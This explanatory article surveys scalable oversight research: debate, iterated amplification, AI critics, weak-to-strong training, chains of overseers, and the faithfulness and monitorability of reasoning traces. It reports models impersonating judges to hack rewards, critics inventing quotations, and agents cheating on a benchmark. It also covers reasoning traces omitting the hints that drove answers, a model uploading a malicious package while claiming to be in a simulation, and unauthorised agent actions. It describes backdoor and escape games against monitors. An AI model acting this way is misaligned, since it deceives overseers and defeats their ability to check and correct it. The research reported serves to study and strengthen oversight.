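The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little.

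### Training models to win

None of these results show what happens when a model is trained against a judge for a long time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve the problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

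Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge approved more and more solutions while a smaller and smaller share of them were correct. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play the critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

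Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate needed adjustments to achieve this. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem, though a subtle error may take more to explain. Even with a limit, the critic eventually stopped acknowledging correct solutions, despite instructions to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking, and the judge became less reliable. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' (2025) finding that debate works less well as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. Letting the solver reply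 restored some of the lost reliability.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contest itself. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training, without training a model, by generating many solutions to each of 28 problems and favouring those that a judge rated highly. On programming problems, this made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but favouring the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made no detectable difference. A difference might appear with stronger selection or harder problems.

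Kenton and colleagues also tested directly whether a critic can learn to convince a judge of the truth. Using the right answers, they rewarded the critic when it brought the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic learned to do this only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for good arguments to be rewarded. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately.

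## Can AI assistants make a human overseer more capable?

In a debate, AI systems compete for the judge's verdict. An overseer can also use AI systems as her own staff, much as a board might hire analysts to go through management's figures. The earliest detailed proposals, from 2018, start by breaking the overseer's question into smaller ones.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. It needs a person who can break a hard question into easier ones, and a model that starts out unable to answer any of them. Training repeats a loop:

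1. The person breaks a question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the person's help.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. A person would be too slow to do this millions of times, so a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

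Suppose a machine always shuffles 64 cards in the same way, and a person who can follow only one shuffle wants to know where the top card ends up after 64. The person can ask an AI model where the card is after 32 shuffles, and then where a card in that position would be after 32 more. The model first learns to answer questions about one shuffle, and the person combines two of its answers to cover two shuffles. The model then learns to do two at once, then four, then eight, and after six doublings it can answer the original question.

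Christiano and colleagues tested the method on a version of this problem and four others like it. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up real problems.

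The reviewer of the online shop's tax code could ask separate questions about tax rates, rounding and refunds. But if she forgets to ask how a discount changes the taxable price, she could reach the wrong conclusion even if every answer she gets is right.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar method for judging work, called recursive reward modelling. The overseer trains an AI agent on a task that she can judge unaided. That agent helps her judge the work of a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the final task is to write a fantasy novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the novel. Because the agent being trained learns from ratings, it may find solutions that neither the overseer nor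 her helpers would have thought of.

Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them. Unlike a typical board, the overseer takes part at every level, including teaching the most junior employees. As the chain grows, she does a smaller share of the judging and has to trust her helpers with more of the details. If nobody checks some aspect of the work, the newest agent may change it in any direction that raises its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what needs checking and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes early in the chain would grow into large ones.

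More recent methods also divide the work. Prover-estimator debate breaks claims into smaller ones but adds an opponent, and process reward models score each step of a solution separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the evidence for process reward models strongest in mathematics, where each step may have a checkable answer. Open-ended work often has no such answers. The paper calls it too early to rank these methods for agents in everyday use.

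### What critics find and what they make up

An AI critic points out flaws in finished work, so the overseer doesn't have to know in advance what to ask. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human-written criticisms of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

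Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they could see eight suggestions from the model. But they might have been accepting suggestions that were wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw, and then judge the criticisms that other labelers made:

| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
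| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but labelers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Labelers who had help still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. The models also seemed to detect flaws that they didn't mention. There was no clear sign that larger models had a smaller gap between their ability to tell that an answer was flawed and their ability to explain what was wrong. A model's failure to report a flaw is therefore not strong evidence that the work is sound.

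Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on human ratings. People who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has missed it, so contractors first hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they'd done. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should have caught. The rest of the training followed the usual steps of RLHF.

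Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

But CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or nonexistent bugs than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and changing how strongly they favored longer ones when choosing among them, though they didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working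 without help.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The critic was useful for choosing which answers to recheck, even though about three-quarters of the problems it reported were not real or were too minor to lower the rating much.

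They didn't test whether a model would improve if it trained on ratings from people assisted by critics, because that would have been expensive. The closest test is the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic kept an AI judge reliable for longer.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having a weaker model criticise a stronger one, which then revises its work. The weaker model only has to suggest a useful direction, not solve the problem or give a verdict. This improved the stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment tests, but the gains depended on the quality of the critiques, so the researchers filtered out poor critiques before training. A human overseer is often in the weaker model's position, since she may notice that something looks odd before she can say what the right answer is.

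### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critics try to improve the overseer's judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn the right lesson even if that judgement stays flawed. For example, a capable model may already know whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. Its teacher then only needs to convey that following the instructions is what matters, and can get some of the examples wrong.

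To test this, they used a small model in place of the human overseer:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the large model gets from its teacher's level towards its own best:

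$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the same student would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct answers, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as capable as they were, but almost nothing from the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10%. Of the three, this task is closest to how developers align models today, because reward models make the same prediction in training on human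 feedback.

Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, especially if they trained for too long. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term didn't help in every setting, and it relies on the student's confident predictions being right.

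Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be too easy. A future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and could learn to give those predictions instead of its best answer. Their large models had also read plenty of human text that showed how to do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

Anthropic returned to the problem in April 2026 with *Automated Alignment Researchers*, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

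The result was less impressive outside the test, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The method estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. On data from Anthropic's real training process, those preferences were too faint to help much, and the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

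Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. Even without cheating, the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and get a score based on the correct answers, an advantage that an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

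### Chains of overseers

A teacher that can't supervise a much stronger model may be able to supervise a slightly stronger one, which can then supervise the next. Burns and colleagues tried this with two models in between. The method substantially improved results in chess, where large gaps between teacher and student had been the problem, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

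Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the chance that such a chain succeeds. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time. A player who is 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91%. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had models play four games, each between an overseer (the Guard) and a model trying to get past it (the Houdini), and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The last column gives the estimated chance of success when the final Houdini is 400 points above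 the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Houdini does | When the Guard wins | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds | It picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five Guards and eliminates one each night | The Guards vote it out before only one of them is left | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw that ordinary tests miss and a particular input triggers | Most of its five readings flag the code, or the Houdini fails to write a working backdoor | 10.0% |
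| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five turns | A narrator model decides that it didn't escape | 9.4% |

Each estimate assumes the best number of steps for that game. More steps make each gap smaller, but they also add chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, a point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles. Let Δ be the total gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *h* the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is

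$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}}\right)^n$$

For example, suppose the total gap is 800 points and the game gives Guards an advantage of 400:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
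| 10 | 80 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

Four steps are best, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If the game gave Guards no advantage, a single step would be best, and using two would lower the chance of success from 0.99% to 0.83%.

When the game strongly favours Guards, failures are rare, and the chance that the chain fails is roughly *n* times the chance that one step fails:

$$n \times 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}$$

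This is smallest when *n* = Δ ln 10 / 400, or about one step for every 174 points. For the four real games, Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the models' ratings and calculated the result for 1 to 20 steps.

Debate's 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by tossing a coin, while a Guard that played the other games at random would almost never win. Debate's much higher score therefore doesn't show that it is five times as safe as reviewing code.

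The headline figures are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 points in general ability, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Engels and colleagues only instructed them to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might be better at it.

Scores in the code game can be misleading. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to detect. The rules also don't penalise a Guard for flagging code that has no backdoor, so a Guard that flagged every program would always win, even though programmers would soon ignore it in practice.

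I think the link between steps is the weakest part of the model. Once a Guard beats a Houdini, the calculation counts a model of the Houdini's ability as a trustworthy Guard for the next step. But catching a model in a lie doesn't make it honest, and a real developer would still have to retrain it and check whether the retraining worked. Engels and colleagues didn't run any chains of steps, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. If one overseer passes a blind spot on to the next, multiplying the separate chances of success gives the wrong answer.

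The calculation still shows that a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole, and that adding steps can make the chain less reliable. But we can't use it to estimate the chance that people will keep control of a real system.

### Saving time or adding understanding?

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, thinks people often misunderstand the main purpose of such methods. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more important case is an AI system that does too much for anyone to check. People could work out whether any one action was good if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every action. Assistants reduce the human time each check takes.

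If people reviewed every code change at Anthropic, an assistant that cut each review from ten minutes to two without lowering its quality would reduce the number of full-time reviewers needed from about 350 to about 70.

Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't far ahead of people. A company that spent its whole budget investigating one suspicious action by such a system could probably understand the action. He accepts that some actions could be too subtle to understand on any budget. Hard-to-supervise tasks are also a problem for his view, because people can spend a long time on them and still make the same mistake.

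The experiments with critics partly support him. McAleese and colleagues thought contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard to spot. A critic can make up for a short review without teaching the reviewer anything. But the critic didn't save time for the labelers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, who found more flaws with its help but took slightly longer.

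*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a way to test whether assistants can also make up for missing expertise. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but non-specialists and current AI systems can't do alone, then see how well non-specialists do with an AI's help. In early trials on exam questions and long texts, people working with an AI system did better than either did alone. But according to *READY or Not* (2026), human-AI teams don't reliably beat their stronger member, and the result depends partly on the reviewer's expertise.

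Developers already use AI to review code, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the volume of output that automated AI research would produce.

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* points out that an overseer who relies on AI assistants to judge whether AI is safe must first know that the assistants are safe. One of its suggestions is to have people judge a system's safety both with and without AI help, and to release the system only if it passes both reviews. A bad assistant could then block a safe system by inventing flaws, but it couldn't get a dangerous one approved unless the unaided reviewers also missed the danger.

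## Do AI explanations report what drove the decision?

The agent that rewrote the online shop's tax code deleted an old rounding function and wrote in its note that it did this for consistency with current accounting practice. A reviewer who suspects that the real reason was a failing test can restore the original code, repair the test so that it passes, and run the agent again several times. If the agent now leaves the function alone, the failing test caused the deletion and the note was unfaithful.

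In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change one factor in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

### Planting a hint

Multiple-choice questions suit this method because a researcher can add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. Suppose it picks B.
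2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
4. Read the reasoning trace. If it works through the chemistry, arrives at C and never brings up the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer.

The model's score is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

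Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks by adding a supposed expert's suggestion or a pattern in the positions of the answers. These biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

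Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Developers later trained reasoning models to think at length before answering, and Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

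Young then tried the same six types, in more explicit wording, on 12 models that anyone can download. The table covers five of them, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the traces:

| Hint | What the model is told | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
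| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be worth including.

Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, at 39.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than they acknowledged social pressure. This is a problem for overseers, who unintentionally apply social pressure whenever they mention the answer they expect.

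A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of traces and 0% of answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, an overseer who sees only the answer misses the hint.

### What hint tests can get wrong

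The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any phrase like "the professor said" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of AI judges. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the looser one. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. Someone who reads "the professor says C, but let me work it out", followed by a neat derivation of C, will probably conclude that the professor's opinion made no difference.

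Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher figure isn't evidence that models have become more honest.

Chance can also make a faithful model look unfaithful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the hinted answer may have given it without the hint. Suppose a model picks C, the hinted answer, on 20% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it. In 100 attempts with the hint, it picks C 50 times, but it would have picked C in about 20 of those anyway. If it mentions the hint only in the other 30, it has disclosed every real influence and still scores only 60%. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make a model's answers as repeatable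 as possible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection and adds that they can vary between runs, so a single run isn't conclusive.

A planted hint is also an unusually simple influence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find out what caused any surprising behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing it.

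An investigation like this costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the method on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning trace.

### Incomplete, invented or deceptive?

A trace that never mentions the professor could be unfaithful in several ways. It may be incomplete, if the model did work through the chemistry but the professor's opinion decided a close case. The chemistry may be a justification the model invented afterwards, if the professor's opinion had already settled the answer. Or the model may have deliberately left the professor out to deceive the reader.

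The hint test gives the same result for all of these. Researchers can learn more by tampering with the trace. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of Claude models. They cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. If a mistake inserted in the chemistry changes the final answer, the model was relying on the chemistry, but if the model answers C whatever the trace contains, it probably wasn't.

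| Explanation | Does it mention the hint? | Does altering the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | No | Usually |
| Invented afterwards | No | Rarely |
| Meant to deceive | No | Could go either way |

Tampering therefore helps to separate an incomplete trace from an invented one, but imperfectly, because a model that spots and corrects the inserted mistake will also keep its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe a further complication in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*: a model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words don't reflect what it is computing.

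Neither test detects deceit, which depends on the model's aim. The closest is a test for hidden messages, in which researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader couldn't see. This doesn't prove deceit, because a private shorthand could develop without any intention to mislead.

Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is some indirect evidence that the model wasn't trying to hide bad influences, since we would expect the reverse pattern if it were. But it could still have been concealing its use of helpful hints, like a student who copies a correct answer and presents it as their own work.

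It can be hard to tell whether the reasoning a model writes down drove its decision. In an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It may have been sincerely mistaken, settled on a belief that let it continue the task, or written an excuse. The trace would look the same in each case, which is one reason researchers want to compare traces with a model's internal activity.

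### Why hard tasks leave a written record

The main argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, is that a trace can be useful without being complete. Monitorability is how reliably a person or an AI monitor can work out what a model is up to, for instance by reading its trace. A trace that omits a great deal could still reveal a plan to cheat.

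Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how information moves through a transformer, the usual design for language models. To write each word or piece of a word, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the top layers can return to the bottom only through the text, which the model rereads before writing the next piece, so the text serves as its working memory.

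Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model must write intermediate results in its text at least nine times. People might not be able to understand what it writes, but models learn from human writing and by default use words much as people do.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think in writing from a tendency to do so. Following a hint takes almost no thought, so a model doesn't need to write about it, and a hint test mostly measures the tendency. A low score is weak evidence about whether a model could plan a long cyberattack without leaving signs of it in the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were hard enough.

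Even the tendency has been useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written "Let's hack" in their traces. Davies and Bearman report a more serious example, the Hugging Face hacking incident, in which AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

The argument applies only to reasoning that a model can't do without writing it out. The tax agent may need to write out its calculation of the tax on a complicated order, but it can decide to delete an inconvenient function without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that incriminating reasoning could stay hidden even during a hard task, and that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

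### Predicting a model from its explanations

If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this directly. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a slightly different patient, such as an older one. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

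$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. A gain of 100% isn't realistic, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, a perfect predictor would have reached only about 78%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and AI models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive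 too.

But any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
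| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than outsiders' guesses, which suggests that they contain some information about the models' decisions that outsiders lack. But the guesses provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so an overseer who finds a self-explanation helpful is mostly learning how a typical model would have reasoned.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A reader who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

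Training may help models report their own behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would have changed their description of a function. The models improved substantially, including on planted hints, which weren't part of this training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. An overseer would benefit more from such explanations, because she often won't know which factor to ask about.

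### When models write less

AI models have had less need to think in writing during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads Astra's trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted change affected Astra's answer. This worked less well than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often nearly empty. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra's traces were longer.

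Trace length didn't fully explain the results. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra's final answers to these questions cited the planted change more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite, and this result gives overseers a reason to read both the trace and the answer. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to call it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's description necessarily deliberate.

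Astra can also do far more without a reasoning trace. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was instructed to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. But the question only required it to recall a name, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text.

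Among other developers, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, according to Davies and Bearman. Anthropic's internal tests keep finding unfaithful reasoning, although less in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much to tell whose traces are most faithful.

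### Reasoning without words

Readable reasoning could disappear. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research. They conclude that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have and will probably lose unless somebody intervenes. They regard the reasoning trace as the most informative thing an overseer can monitor today.

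The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, explains that "latent reasoning" designs let a model reason entirely in its internal state. Such a model could pass the numbers from its top layers straight back to the bottom instead of turning them into words. It would then have a working memory that people can't read, and the argument that hard tasks leave a written record would no longer apply. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may also store the notes they keep between tasks, which are now mostly text, as lists of numbers.

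Developers have a commercial reason to adopt latent reasoning, in which a model reasons without putting its steps into words. Davies and Bearman expect that this could make models faster and more capable. They know of no leading model confirmed to use it, and the experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether it will become the dominant approach.

A less drastic design keeps the written trace but runs information through the same layers several times before each word. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm after a news report that Astra used a new architecture, which could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

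OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. At twice the depth, the 1,000-step calculation in the earlier example would have to pass through the text at least four times instead of nine. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), which the same site carries in translation, argues that nobody has shown that the design is the cause. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they may need to write out less of their reasoning. That cause would be more innocent, but an overseer would still have less to read.

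Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable improved their traces, even in models whose monitorability had already declined. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Developers also have to do this training carefully, because penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach it to leave things out.

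## What happens when an AI is trained to give explanations that people accept?

Training on human feedback rewards explanations that labelers find plausible, whether or not they are faithful. It will therefore favour an unfaithful explanation whenever the truth would put the labeler off.

Suppose the agent that rewrote the online shop's tax-calculation code can't work out how to handle tax on refunds. It can admit this in its note, or guess and present the guess as standard accounting practice. In training, it earns 1 point when the reviewer approves the change and loses 1 point when she catches a bluff. If it admits the problem, she approves the change anyway 40% of the time and otherwise sends it back, which scores 0.

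| Share of bluffs the reviewer catches | Average reward for admitting | Average reward for bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.0 |

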